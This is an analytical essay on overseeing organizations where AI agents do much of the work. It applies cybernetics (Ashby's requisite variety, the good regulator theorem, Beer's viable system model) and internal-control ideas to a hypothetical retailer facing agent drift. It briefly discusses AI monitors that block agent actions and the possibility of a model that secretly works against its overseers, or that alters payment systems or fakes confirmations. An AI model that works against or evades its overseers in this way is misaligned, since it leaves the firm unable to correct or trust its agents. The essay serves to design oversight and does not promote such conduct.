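# Designing oversight for organizations where AI agents do much of the work

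## What changes when agents do the work

An AI agent is an AI system that plans several steps and carries them out using tools, with limited human direction. The tools might be a payment system, a customer database or a programmer's terminal, so an agent's output is often an action that takes effect before anyone has looked at it. Firms have begun to hand whole operations to agents, sometimes thousands at once, with a small staff to watch them. The staff must notice and correct work that departs from what the firm intends, although they see only a small part of what the agents do.

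The general problem is older than AI agents. Since the 1950s, researchers in organizational cybernetics, the study of how organizations regulate themselves, have asked how a few people can govern a system far busier than they are. Accountants and auditors developed practical answers for firms with human staff. More recently, AI-safety researchers have built tools for monitoring AI agents.

### Agents, employees and automation

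Firms have automated work for decades without needing a new theory of oversight. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, distinguishes agents from ordinary automation: "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal." In ordinary automation, a developer writes the policy, which maps what the system observes to what it does, before the system runs. Foster's example is a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps a group of servers in a state an engineer has specified. When the servers depart from that state, the program applies a known series of corrections. An agent built on a language model works out its course of action while it runs, from a goal in ordinary language, its observations and its memory.

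A manager can read, test and approve a rule that refunds any purchase under $50 returned within 30 days. If the firm instead tells an agent to settle complaints fairly, the manager has no such rule to read, because the agent decides what to do only when a complaint arrives. Permissions, interfaces and computing budgets still limit the agent, as Foster grants, and the firm can inspect those limits in advance. But the firm can check what the agent does within them only during or after the event.

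Nobody can read a human clerk's policy any more than an agent's, and firms have managed. But a clerk settles only a few dozen complaints a day, and colleagues within earshot hear about the odd ones. A group of agents that takes 100,000 actions a day takes a thousand in under fifteen minutes, so a misunderstanding can affect a thousand cases before anyone has opened the first.

Five hundred copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, whereas five hundred clerks will make many kinds of mistake, and some will object to an instruction that others follow. Because the market is concentrated, this is a concern across firms as well as within them. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributed 136.1 million public code contributions to AI agents, 77% of them to a single product, Anthropic's Claude Code, though the share is rough because the units differ from one agent to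 another. Sameness also has an advantage, because a fault that a reviewer finds in one copy is probably present in the others, and one correction can reach them all.

Agents can also change their behavior more suddenly than a clerk, whose habits shift slowly. A supplier can replace a model overnight, and every agent that runs on it may then behave differently while keeping the same job, permissions and name. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the European Union's AI Act rests on a tacit assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable once it is in use, and that agents strain this assumption.

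### How far delegation has gone

Firms have delegated more to AI in software than in any other kind of work. At Google, AI generated 25% of new code in October 2024, 50% by the autumn of 2025 and 75% in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Engineers review that code. Snap's share is at least 65%, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Anthropic says its own share is above 90%, and its developers each produce about eight times as much code as they did before coding agents. But The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* quotes the company's admission that this multiple is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

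It is hard to infer much about oversight from such shares, since a person may have directed every line. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is more useful. Google found that automation had reached some components of its AI research and development but that humans remained involved, and it found no significant end-to-end acceleration. A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief of the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, sounded less reserved. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. That bears on how fast the laboratory is moving but does not contradict the finding that humans remain involved.

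Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how computing power is used. Yang's *Claude Already "Leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D Work* (in Chinese) reports that in August 2026 Claude, Anthropic's model, led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work while people gave high-level instructions and supervised. About 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at the same time. Claude had not become fully autonomous in any of the kinds of work that Anthropic measured.

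Agents at OpenAI finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (the running of trained models), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Researchers there often run several agent sessions at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

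Human work has meanwhile become the bottleneck. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains in writing code shrink on the way to finished releases, which they attribute to human bottlenecks later in the process. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how readily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value so far below 1 means that extra AI output adds little without more human effort. A firm whose releases are held up by human work has an obvious reason to reduce its human checks.

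Outside software, the evidence is thinner and older. In a late-2025 survey of more than 500 technical leaders for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% had agents doing more than single-step work, but Anthropic sells agents and so has a commercial interest in the result. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) classified nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, where each call is a single step in which an agent uses a tool. Almost half were for software engineering. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. A firm that runs most of its daily business through agents, with a handful of people watching, is therefore still ahead of what these studies found, though it may not be for long, given how far Anthropic's own research moved between February and August.

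### The control loop and drift

An online retailer might use agents to issue refunds, pay suppliers, change prices and update customers' accounts. Suppose the agents together take 100,000 consequential actions a day, meaning actions that affect money, goods, people, or records other than the agents' own working notes. The firm employs 20 reviewers, who can each properly examine 50 actions in an eight-hour day, at a little under ten minutes per action. Together they examine 1,000 actions a day, so their coverage, the share of actions that someone examines, is 1%.

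*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires, among other things, a working control loop with three functions: sensing, decision-making and intervention. At the retailer, reviewers and automatic reports do the sensing. Managers decide whether the findings show a problem and what to do about it, and they intervene by rewriting instructions, withdrawing permissions, stopping agents or reversing their actions. Each agent also runs its own small loop for each case, and the firm's loop encloses all of these.

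Sensing, decision-making and intervention can each fail while the others work. According to Chin and colleagues, sensing can fail because information is distorted, coarse or late, decision-making because of paralysis or rigidity, and intervention because action is badly timed or badly placed. A retailer that finds a fault on Monday but can't change its agents' instructions until the end of the month lacks control, even though its sensing worked. Chin and colleagues also point out that disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it.

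Drift is the disruption that most concerns an overseer here. It occurs when what agents do departs lastingly from what the firm intends, and it can happen even if no single action looks wrong. For example, refunding one customer with a weak case may be defensible, but several thousand more such refunds each month change the firm's refund policy without anyone having decided to change it.

Model updates cause the most abrupt changes. Suppose the old version of a retailer's model passed doubtful complaints to a person and the new one settles them itself. The retailer's refunds could jump overnight, even if the new version does better on every general test.

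Changes to instructions or data can have the same effect, even if the model stays the same. If someone in marketing adds a line about keeping loyal customers happy to the agents' shared instructions, the agents might start waiving return deadlines. Or a supplier might start quoting prices without tax, and the agents might keep setting retail prices as if tax were included.

An agent system can also start to fail because its environment changes, even when the system itself does not. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how Anthropic had Claude run a vending machine in its offices, where it lost money and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Results improved substantially with newer models and better oversight tools, including a second agent acting as chief executive. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation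 5 and ordered live fish. These trials were small and closer to anecdote than experiment, but the system's good results at Anthropic did not carry over to new customers, even though the software was the same.

Agents can pass errors to one another. One agent at the retailer wrongly records in the shared notes that a certain supplier accepts returns without an authorization number. Other agents find the note, act on it and log their cases as closed. By the time a reviewer checks, many closed cases seem to confirm the note.

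The last source is the people. A reviewer lets a missing explanation pass on a busy afternoon, nothing bad follows, and within a few months cases without explanations are normal. A pattern in Anthropic's autonomy study could contribute to this. New users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with some 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic interprets as a sign of active monitoring. That interpretation is plausible for a programmer watching one agent at work, but less so for a reviewer who sees one action in a hundred, after the fact.

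### Three traditions of oversight

Cybernetics is the general study of control and communication in machines, living things and organizations. Its practitioners ask what any regulator needs to keep a system within bounds. Two of its results matter most for the retailer. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum for the range of responses an overseer needs. The management theorist Stafford Beer's viable system model describes the functions an organization needs to survive. Both are general enough to apply when the workers aren't human, but that generality also means they offer few procedures.

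Internal control is the set of processes that give a firm reasonable assurance about its operations, its reporting and its compliance with the law. The best-known framework comes from COSO, a committee sponsored by American accounting and finance associations. A typical control is separation of duties, which prevents any single party from both carrying out a task and approving it. Audit adds an independent check on whether the controls work. Accountants developed these practices to guard against error and fraud by people, who work at human speed and fear dismissal.

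AI-safety monitoring is the youngest of the traditions and the only one designed for AI agents. Its practitioners usually rely on a monitor, an automated system, often an AI model, that reads agents' records and flags or blocks suspect actions. Many also plan for a model that secretly works against its overseers, which neither Beer nor the accountants had to consider. Monitoring already happens on a large scale. By Yang's account, Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from August 2026, and its monitors blocked about one in 47,000, or upwards of 20,000 in the month. Yang notes that this is not the rate of errors or of dangerous acts. It also doesn't show how many bad decisions the monitors missed.

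### Two drifts at the retailer

We use two invented cases to test what each tradition offers. In drift A, a new kind of serious bad action appears in 1 of every 1,000 actions. For example, agents might start changing suppliers' bank details in response to an email, without confirming the request another way. That makes 100 such changes a day, any of which could send a large payment to a thief. If the reviewers pick their 1,000 actions at random, they will see an average of one of these changes a day, and on many days they will see none.

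In drift B, a known minor error becomes slightly more common. Agents have always entered the wrong reason for a return in 0.5% of actions, and the rate now rises to 0.6%. The retailer's daily count of these errors rises from 500 to 600, which adds 36,500 over a year, enough to mislead whoever uses the records to decide which products to drop. In the reviewers' daily sample, the expected count rises from five to six, but chance alone commonly moves it by two in either direction. Reviewers could detect drift A from a single case, provided they recognized it as new and serious, but with drift B they could judge every sampled case correctly and still not know that anything had changed.

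## How much capacity an overseer needs

How many overseers a system needs depends on how many situations require different responses, and on how well the overseers can tell those situations apart. One person with a master switch can protect a whole factory if stopping the machines is always enough. So the retailer's 20 reviewers aren't necessarily too few just because they examine only 1% of what its agents do.

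### Ashby's table

Ashby derived his law of requisite variety from a simple game in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). A player called D picks a disturbance. A second player, R (for regulator), sees the pick and chooses a response. A table that both players can see fixes the outcome of each pairing. Ashby's smallest table has three disturbances, numbered 1 to 3, and three responses, α, β and γ:

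| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can get outcome a every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. R could force b or c just as reliably.

Now suppose there are 12 disturbances and only three responses. D sets the hour hand of a clock to any of the 12 hours, and R may turn it back by zero, one or two hours. R can bring the hand to 12 from 12, 1 or 2, to 3 from 3, 4 or 5, and so on around the dial, so R can ensure that it always ends at 12, 3, 6 or 9. R cannot reduce the number of final positions below four, because each can be reached from at most three starting hours, one for each response, and 12/3 = 4.

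Variety is the number of distinguishable states, and Ashby usually took its logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction. In base 2 the unit is the bit. The disturbances have a variety of log2 12, about 3.58 bits, and the responses have log2 3, about 1.58 bits. The variety of the outcomes is at least the difference, which is exactly 2 bits, or four positions. In general, V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses), which Ashby summarized as "only variety can destroy variety". R therefore has to double the number of responses to halve the minimum number of outcomes.

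The proof requires that no response give the same outcome for two different disturbances, an assumption missing from the slogan. In the table, this means no column contains a repeat. The clock meets the assumption because turning the hand back one hour from two different hours always leaves it at two different hours. Given the assumption, the law is a fact about how entries can be arranged in a rectangular table, and no experiment or invention can overturn it. A firm can still ask whether its own table meets the assumption.

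Counting states ignores the fact that some disturbances are rare. Ashby therefore gave a second version in terms of entropy, written H, which is the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. If D is the disturbance, R the response and E the outcome, then

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

Here H(R|D) is the uncertainty about the response that remains for someone who knows the disturbance. The assumption about repeats becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), meaning that for a given response, outcomes are at least as uncertain as disturbances. The joint uncertainty about D and R equals both H(D) + H(R|D) and H(R) + H(D|R). By the assumption, it is no more than H(R) + H(E|R), the joint uncertainty about R and E, which cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). So H(D) + H(R|D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), and subtracting H(R) from both sides gives the law.

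The H(R|D) term matters when R's responses vary even for the same disturbance. If R plays the clock game well and all hours are equally likely, H(R|D) is zero and the bound is again 2 bits. If R chooses each move at random, H(R|D) equals H(R), the two terms cancel, and the hand is as unpredictable as before. An overseer gains nothing from having many possible responses unless it matches them to the disturbances.

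### When one response is enough

The assumption about repeats doesn't hold in many real systems. Suppose R gains a fourth move on the clock, "set the hand to 12". That move leads to the same outcome from all 12 hours, so R needs no other. "Halt" can do the same job in a firm. Thousands of different faults might lead an agent to send a wrong payment, and blocking the payment handles all of them if a blocked payment is acceptable. Often it isn't, because halting causes problems of its own.

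Ashby allowed for such cases by lowering the minimum by log k when the same outcome can appear k times in a column. With 12 disturbances, three responses and k = 4, the minimum is zero bits, so a single outcome is possible. He also contrasted a tortoise's shell, which makes many different blows almost harmless without any information about them, with a fencer who wears no armor and has to watch the opponent closely to parry each thrust. At the retailer, a fixed ceiling on refunds works like the shell, and a reviewer who reads each complaint works like the fencer.

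*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Principia Cybernetica, objects to Ashby's slogan with the example of a bacterium, which finds food and avoids poisons in a complex environment even though it can only increase or decrease its random movements. This is a fair objection to the slogan but not to the theorem, whose assumption excludes such cases. Ashby himself described a regulator much like the bacterium, which he called a vetoer. It distinguishes only acceptable from unacceptable states. Whenever the state is unacceptable, it disturbs the system until the system happens to settle in an acceptable one.

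A reviewer who rejects an agent's draft and tells it to try again is a vetoer. Vetoing suits AI agents because they can produce alternatives quickly, but the reviewer still has to recognize a bad draft. So an overseer may need very few responses but still have to tell many situations apart.

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate requirements. It calls the range of situations a system can represent its internal variety and the range of its responses its output variety, and it takes the smaller of the two as the limit on what the system can handle. The paper discusses an agent facing its task, but the distinction applies equally to an overseer facing agents. However, the paper's version of Ashby's law requires a regulator to have at least as much variety as whatever it controls, and it omits the assumption about repeats. A halt switch is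 a counterexample to the law in that form, so overseers need not match agents state for state.

### Which differences matter

The number of responses needed also depends on which outcomes count as different. For Ashby, outcomes are values of the essential variables, the quantities that must stay within limits for the system to count as under control. He gave the example of a press photographer who has to deal with 20 subjects that differ in exposure and distance, so the camera needs at least 20 settings. The subjects also differ in many other ways, but those differences don't require more settings.

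Likewise, most differences among the retailer's 100,000 daily actions don't affect a given essential variable. In drift A, the overseer mainly needs to know whether anyone confirmed each change of bank details by another route. The answer is yes or no, however many suppliers, banks and emails are involved.

The law doesn't help a firm choose its essential variables, because Ashby assumed that someone had already decided which outcomes were acceptable. If the retailer's managers decide that only lost money counts, the wrong return reasons in drift B don't matter, at least until the managers drop the wrong products.

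Managers can also relax the requirement by accepting more outcomes. On the clock, R needs only three moves if 12, 3, 6 and 9 are all acceptable, but 12 moves if only 12 o'clock is. Ashby listed this lowering of standards as one way to make regulation possible, though he thought it somewhat trivial.

He was more interested in constraints, which are regularities that make the real variety of disturbances smaller than it looks. He argued that the main difficulty in regulating a system is usually the variety of the disturbances, not the system's size. If the disturbances depend on one another, a regulator that seemed much too small may be big enough. Drift A has such a constraint if all 100 bad changes a day come from one misunderstanding, because the retailer then needs to correct one instruction instead of making 100 separate corrections. Such constraints should be common among agents because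 copies of one model tend to share their mistakes, though a thief who keeps inventing new approaches would weaken them.

### Attenuation and amplification

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) credits Stafford Beer with turning Ashby's law into practical advice for managers. Managers can use limits, rules and summaries to reduce the variety that reaches them (attenuation), or use tools and delegates to increase the range of situations they can handle (amplification).

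A limit, such as a ceiling on refunds, attenuates what agents do, whereas a daily summary attenuates only what managers see. The summary is useful if it omits differences that don't matter, but it can just as easily omit the ones that do. For example, a daily count of updated supplier records would hardly change under drift A, even if 100 of the updates sent payments to thieves.

Limits on agents also create work, because somebody has to decide the cases that agents no longer can. If a new limit sends 2% of the retailer's actions to the reviewers, they will receive 2,000 cases a day but have time for only 1,000.

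Amplification doesn't increase anyone's own capacity. Ashby reckoned that Hitler's regulatory control over Germany amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that this remained to be tested. A dictator's officials together regulate far more than that, but they use their own eyes and judgment. Likewise, a monitor that reads all 100,000 of the retailer's daily actions becomes a second regulator with its own view of the agents, and the reviewers have to regulate the monitor as well.

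### How much feedback can add

Ashby also expressed his law as a limit on communication. A regulator's capacity to regulate cannot exceed its capacity as a communication channel. One of his exercises concerns a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each able to maneuver with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at two bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million that complete regulation would need. In a follow-up exercise, the general can dictate orders at 500 bits a minute for 12 hours a day, and the resulting 360,000 bits would be too few for complete regulation even with perfect intelligence.

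Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a more general limit in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000). They compared open-loop control, in which a controller acts without observing the system, with feedback control, in which it observes first. If ΔH is the reduction in uncertainty about the system's state, then

ΔH(feedback) ≤ ΔH(best open loop) + I(X;C).

The open-loop term is the largest reduction any fixed action can achieve, from any starting distribution of states. I(X;C), the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C, is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Feedback can therefore improve on open-loop control by at most the information the controller has about the system.

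Both versions of the clock game fit this result. Turning the hand back by a fixed amount doesn't reduce uncertainty about where it is, so the open-loop term is zero. A player who chooses among three moves uses log2 3 bits of information about the hour, so that is the most uncertainty the player can remove. By contrast, "set the hand to 12" removes all 3.58 bits without anyone looking at the clock. A controller with plenty of information may still fall short of the upper bound if that information arrives too late or concerns the wrong things.

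By a rough calculation, the retailer's reviewers get little information about drift A. Suppose that each action has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of being bad. The uncertainty about any one action is then only about 0.0114 bits, because nearly all actions are fine. For all 100,000 actions, the total is about 1,140 bits a day. Reviewers who judge 1,000 random actions without a mistake obtain about 11 of those bits, far too few to identify every bad action. But if all the bad actions share a cause, recognizing one of them may be enough.

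The timing of the information matters as well. In Ashby's example, the thermostat on a water bath cannot react to a cold flask until the water has begun to cool. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, called this error-controlled regulation. They argued that it can never remove all variation, because the regulator learns about a disturbance only through the variation it is supposed to prevent. A cause-controlled regulator, which receives information about the disturbance itself, can in principle be perfect. For example, a cow's nervous system senses cold air at the skin and raises heat production before the blood cools. For the retailer, checking bank details before any money leaves is cause-controlled, while counting complaints from unpaid suppliers is error-controlled.

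### Does an overseer need a model?

Telukunta and colleagues cite Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem to show that an oversight system must contain a model of the agents it regulates. Conant and Ashby's paper is better known for the claim in its title than for its proof, which establishes a narrower result.

In their setup, a system S takes various states with fixed probabilities. A regulator R responds to each state, possibly with some randomness, and the state and the response together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it minimizes H(Z), the entropy of the outcomes. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping from S to R, a rule that assigns exactly one response to each state.

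To prove this, suppose an optimal regulator uses two different responses to the same state, and they lead to different outcomes. It could then use one response more often and the other less, to make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal. That would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Every response that an optimal regulator uses in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. The regulator can drop all but one of these responses without loss, which leaves a mapping from states to responses.

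A "model" in this sense is just a fixed rule for responding to states, and the rule may assign the same response to every state. An office that halted every agent, whatever it was doing, would count as a model of the agents if halting made the outcomes uniform. Low entropy doesn't mean that the outcomes are good. A retailer that refuses every refund has perfectly uniform outcomes but angers many customers. Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, though they considered these unnecessarily complex.

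The researcher John Wentworth has sharply criticized the gap between the title of Conant and Ashby's paper and its theorem. In a passage quoted in a comment on *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he notes that people usually take model-making to mean reconstructing a system's variables and structure from information about them. In that sense, he writes, Conant and Ashby's claim is "simply false".

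Wentworth and others have tried to prove a claim closer to the title. In Wentworth's version, the regulator has incomplete data about the system, and its best response depends on how probable each possible state is, given that data. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this work to outcomes that depend partly on chance. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) treats the world and the regulator as Turing machines (idealized computers) that exchange symbols over shared tapes.

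Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) redefine "model" in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. They start with an agent, its environment and a "good set" of acceptable joint states, such as those in which a room is between 19°C and 25°C. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains some group of joint states that the agent and environment never leave once they enter it. Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about the environment that update consistently as the agent receives new inputs.

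This theorem covers every good regulator, not just the simplest, but the model is partly the observer's interpretation and may be trivial. Virgo and colleagues use this to explain how simple robots can do their jobs with no apparent model. Their proof also covers only deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, which are very different from a business full of language-model agents, and they say that the extension to systems involving chance is not obvious.

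These theorems therefore give limited support to the advice that Telukunta and colleagues draw from Conant and Ashby's original theorem. They recommend that supervisors work from structured descriptions of agents' intents, permitted behavior and deviations, not from raw records. The advice may be good, since people read raw records slowly, but a fixed rule for responding to raw records would satisfy the theorem equally well. An overseer must have some way to distinguish situations that need different responses, and the theorem does not specify what form that should take.

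### Testing the CASE conditions

Telukunta and colleagues go further than most writers in trying to turn Ashby's law into a requirement for firms. Their CASE framework applies a different discipline at each of four levels: control theory for single agents, the theory of complex adaptive systems for groups of agents, cybernetics for teams of people and agents, and engineering operations for whole fleets. At the level of human-agent teams they set two conditions. The first is

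H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where A is the agents' behavior that needs regulation and O is the oversight system.

The problem is that every oversight system meets this condition. The right-hand side is the mutual information between A and O, which also equals H(O) − H(O|A). Entropy is never negative for discrete variables, so the right-hand side can't exceed H(O). Even a reviewer who approves everything passes. H(O) is zero, and because the approvals reveal nothing about the agents, H(A|O) equals H(A), so the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. A reviewer who decides by tossing a fair coin also passes, because H(O) is one bit and the right-hand side is still zero.

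To make this a real test, the firm must specify how many bits of uncertainty about the agents' behavior, ε, oversight may leave. H(O) must then be at least H(A) − ε. With 12 equally likely kinds of behavior, the overseer needs at least three distinguishable responses if the tolerance is 2 bits, and at least six if it is 1 bit. The coin-tosser has only two responses and fails in both cases. But someone who chose among six responses by rolling a die would still pass, even though those responses carry no information about the agents. The firm should therefore require the mutual information itself to be at least H(A) − ε, which would rule out the die-roller.

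Even the repaired test could mislead the retailer, because entropy measures how unpredictable something is, not how much harm it does. The wrong return reasons in drift B affect 0.6% of actions and account for about 0.053 bits of uncertainty per action. The changed bank details in drift A account for about 0.011 bits. By this measure, the clerical errors count more than four times as much as payments to thieves. A better limit would be set directly on an essential variable, such as the number of unconfirmed changes to bank details that take effect in a day.

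The second CASE condition is

human variety × gain ≥ agent variety,

and it must hold at the busiest moment, not just on average. The gain comes from measures such as automated triage, summaries, escalation and AI assistance. Unlike the first condition, this one can fail, provided that someone measures all three terms independently. Telukunta and colleagues describe it as falsifiable and want firms to block deployment whenever it does not hold.

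However, they give no value for any of the three terms, and they describe earlier applications of Ashby's law to AI governance as qualitative. They acknowledge that the entropy of agents' behavior is hard to estimate precisely in production, but expect firms to approximate it from operating data. Their surveys of incidents, tools and firms support other parts of the framework but do not measure these quantities.

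A firm that wanted to measure them would first have to choose the units. Multiplying variety by a gain makes sense if variety is a count of states. If variety is measured in bits, as in the first condition, the firm should add the base-2 logarithm of the gain instead, so a hundredfold gain adds about 6.6 bits.

The retailer cannot avoid the problem by using its workload to set the gain it needs. Its agents take 100 times as many actions as its reviewers can examine, but this ratio does not measure how many kinds of situation the reviewers must handle. For example, 1,000 routine refunds may all need the same response. If gain were measured by workload, a triage tool that passes one action in 100 to the reviewers would have a gain of 100 even if it discarded every bad action. Any useful measure of gain must therefore account for recall, the share of bad actions that the tool catches among those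 it examines.

Telukunta and colleagues also argue that agents' variety grows combinatorially with the number of agents, their tools and their autonomy, while people's variety stays fixed. They conclude that unaided human oversight fails "mathematically, not managerially". The number of possible pairs does grow quickly, from 45 with 10 agents to 124,750 with 500. But this growth overwhelms an overseer only to the extent that different interactions need different responses. If one switch can stop all the agents, and stopping them is acceptable, the number of pairs hardly matters.

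Their practical warning, which they call the zero-touch deployment paradox, is more convincing. They argue that the easier a firm makes it to launch agents, the sooner the agents exceed a fixed capacity for oversight. They say they saw this on platforms they operated, where oversight became the limit on growth once releases were automatic. This evidence is their own account of a few settings, but it does not depend on an estimate of entropy.

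### What a system can do and what it will do

Any measure of variety has to account for the fact that systems don't always use the capacity they have. Chin and colleagues distinguish intrinsic variety, which is what a system can do, from effective variety, which is what it will do. They argue that Ashby's law concerns effective variety. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard will still let the room get cold if someone has configured it never to run at full power. They also treat time as part of variety, since a thermostat that checks the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, however powerful the heater.

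Overseers can easily overestimate their capacity if they count only intrinsic variety. The retailer's reviewers may have the authority to suspend any agent, but they cannot do so on Saturday if a suspension needs a manager's signature and the manager is away until Monday. The same is true if they are too nervous to use their authority.

An overseer of AI agents risks counting only effective variety, the range of things the agents actually do, and overlooking what they could do. Permissions determine what the retailer's agents can do, while the model, its instructions and its data determine what they will do within those permissions. Drift changes the agents' behavior even if their permissions stay the same. If the retailer plans its oversight around what agents did last month, an overnight model update can make the plan obsolete. A payment system that blocks any change of bank details without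 separate confirmation would still limit the agents after the update, as long as they can't alter the system or fake the confirmation.

Tighter limits also make agents less able to handle their own work. Chin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between variety and alignment. In their example, a delivery company rarely wants its drivers to have unlimited discretion, because although discretion would help them handle unexpected problems, it would also give them more ways to depart from the company's goals. The retailer faces the same choice with refunds. Agents that follow a strict refund table will seldom surprise the reviewers, but when a customer writes that a new washing machine has flooded the kitchen, which the table doesn't cover, the agent can only pass the case to one of the 20 reviewers.

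## The functions an organization needs

A reviewer can settle the claim for the flooded kitchen, but someone at the retailer also has to decide whether the firm will pay for such damage in future, set money aside for it, and find out whether other machines of the same make leak. Ashby's law concerns the total range of responses a firm needs, but not how to divide the work of choosing them. Stafford Beer's viable system model (VSM) is an attempt to describe how to divide that work.

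*The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) defines a viable system as one capable of independent existence. Beer claimed that every such system, whether an animal, a firm or a state, has the same five functions, and that together they are necessary and sufficient for viability. He worked on the model for 30 years, starting from his experience running an army unit in the late 1940s and working as production controller of a steelworks.

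### The five functions

Beer numbered the functions from System One to System Five. Each is a kind of work rather than a department, so one person, such as the owner of a corner shop, may perform all five. Raúl Espejo, who had worked with Beer in Chile, gives the plainest account of them with Gill in *The Viable System Model as a Framework for Understanding Organizations*.

Operations (System One) is the work the firm exists to do. The retailer has four operating units, which handle refunds, supplier payments, prices and customer accounts. Each unit receives requests and records from outside, and goals and a budget from its managers. The decisions it makes are its share of the 100,000 daily actions. Without operations, a firm has no business. Operations can also fail when a unit exists but can't act, for instance because every refund waits for a signature.

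Coordination (System Two) keeps the units from getting in each other's way. It uses information about their plans and use of shared resources to set schedules, common standards and rules about who goes first. For example, if the pricing agents cut the price of a jacket, customers may return jackets they bought at the old price and buy them again at the new one. The pricing agents then mistake the returns for weak demand and cut the price further. The pricing and returns units are both doing their jobs correctly, but the firm loses money on every round. A shared rule that refunds the price difference without a return would end the loop. Espejo and Gill stress that coordination works by mutual adjustment, and that the better it works, the less managers need to impose from above. Without it, units fight over resources, according to a 1983 article that Beer quotes with approval.

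Daily management (System Three) runs the operating units as a whole. It receives reports on results and spending, and sets goals, budgets and limits. Espejo and Gill want it to give direct orders only in exceptional cases. They also want it to use a separate audit channel to check the reports against what is happening in the units. Without daily management, each unit can do well by its own measure while the firm does badly. For example, the refunds unit might close complaints quickly by paying all of them.

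Scanning (System Four) is the study of the outside world and the future. It involves interpreting news of markets, technology, law and suppliers in light of an up-to-date picture of the firm, then proposing changes. At the retailer, scanning should reveal that a supplier is about to replace the agents' model, or that thieves have found a new way to imitate a vendor's emails. A firm without it may run smoothly until its surroundings change. Espejo and Gill also warn of the opposite failure, in which a firm collects more outside information than it can interpret.

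Daily management and scanning tend to conflict, because daily management is meant to run the present firm efficiently and scanning is meant to change it. *Develop AI Agents for System Engineering in Factorio* (2025), which proposes training agents in a factory-building video game, treats this as a general conflict between efficiency and flexibility and leaves it to System Five to arbitrate.

System Five sets policy. It decides what the firm is for, which outcomes it will not accept, and how to settle conflicts between present and future needs. It also chooses the essential variables, a choice Ashby's law leaves open. Policymakers can attend to very little of what happens in a firm, so Espejo and Gill have them make few decisions, mostly on questions that managers and scanners have already debated. If policymakers don't make these decisions, the operating units will make them one case at a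 time.

### Units within units

Beer's model is recursive. In his words, "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system." The retailer's refunds unit therefore needs all five functions. Its agents do the operating work, and a queue stops two of them from handling the same claim. A manager controls the unit's budget, and someone tracks new kinds of refund fraud. The unit also has its own idea of a fair refund, which has to fit the firm's.

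Espejo and Gill stop dividing an organization when they reach a small team with a complete task, although they accept that in theory one person is also a viable system. It is hard to argue that one refund agent is viable, because people set its goal, budget and instructions, and it would be alarming if the agent could revise them. So the smallest viable unit at the retailer is probably a group of agents and the people who manage them.

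Beer also based his case for local autonomy on recursion. Customers and suppliers produce far more variety than any head office can follow, so the units closest to them have to absorb most of it. *Delegated Autonomy in Multi-Agency Viable Systems* describes maximum operational autonomy as a fundamental condition of viability in the VSM. Beer still thought autonomy needed limits, because a company that buys another and leaves it completely free is likely to face a reverse takeover by that subsidiary.

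Local knowledge can make oversight more efficient. Suppose that supplier payments account for 10,000 of the retailer's 100,000 daily actions, and that five of the 20 reviewers move to that unit, where they can examine 250 actions a day. In drift A, all 100 of the bad changes of bank details each day fall within this unit, so a random sample of 250 will contain 2.5 of them on average. The full staff of 20, sampling from the whole firm, would see an average of one. Reviewers who know the unit can find more by looking only at changes of bank details.

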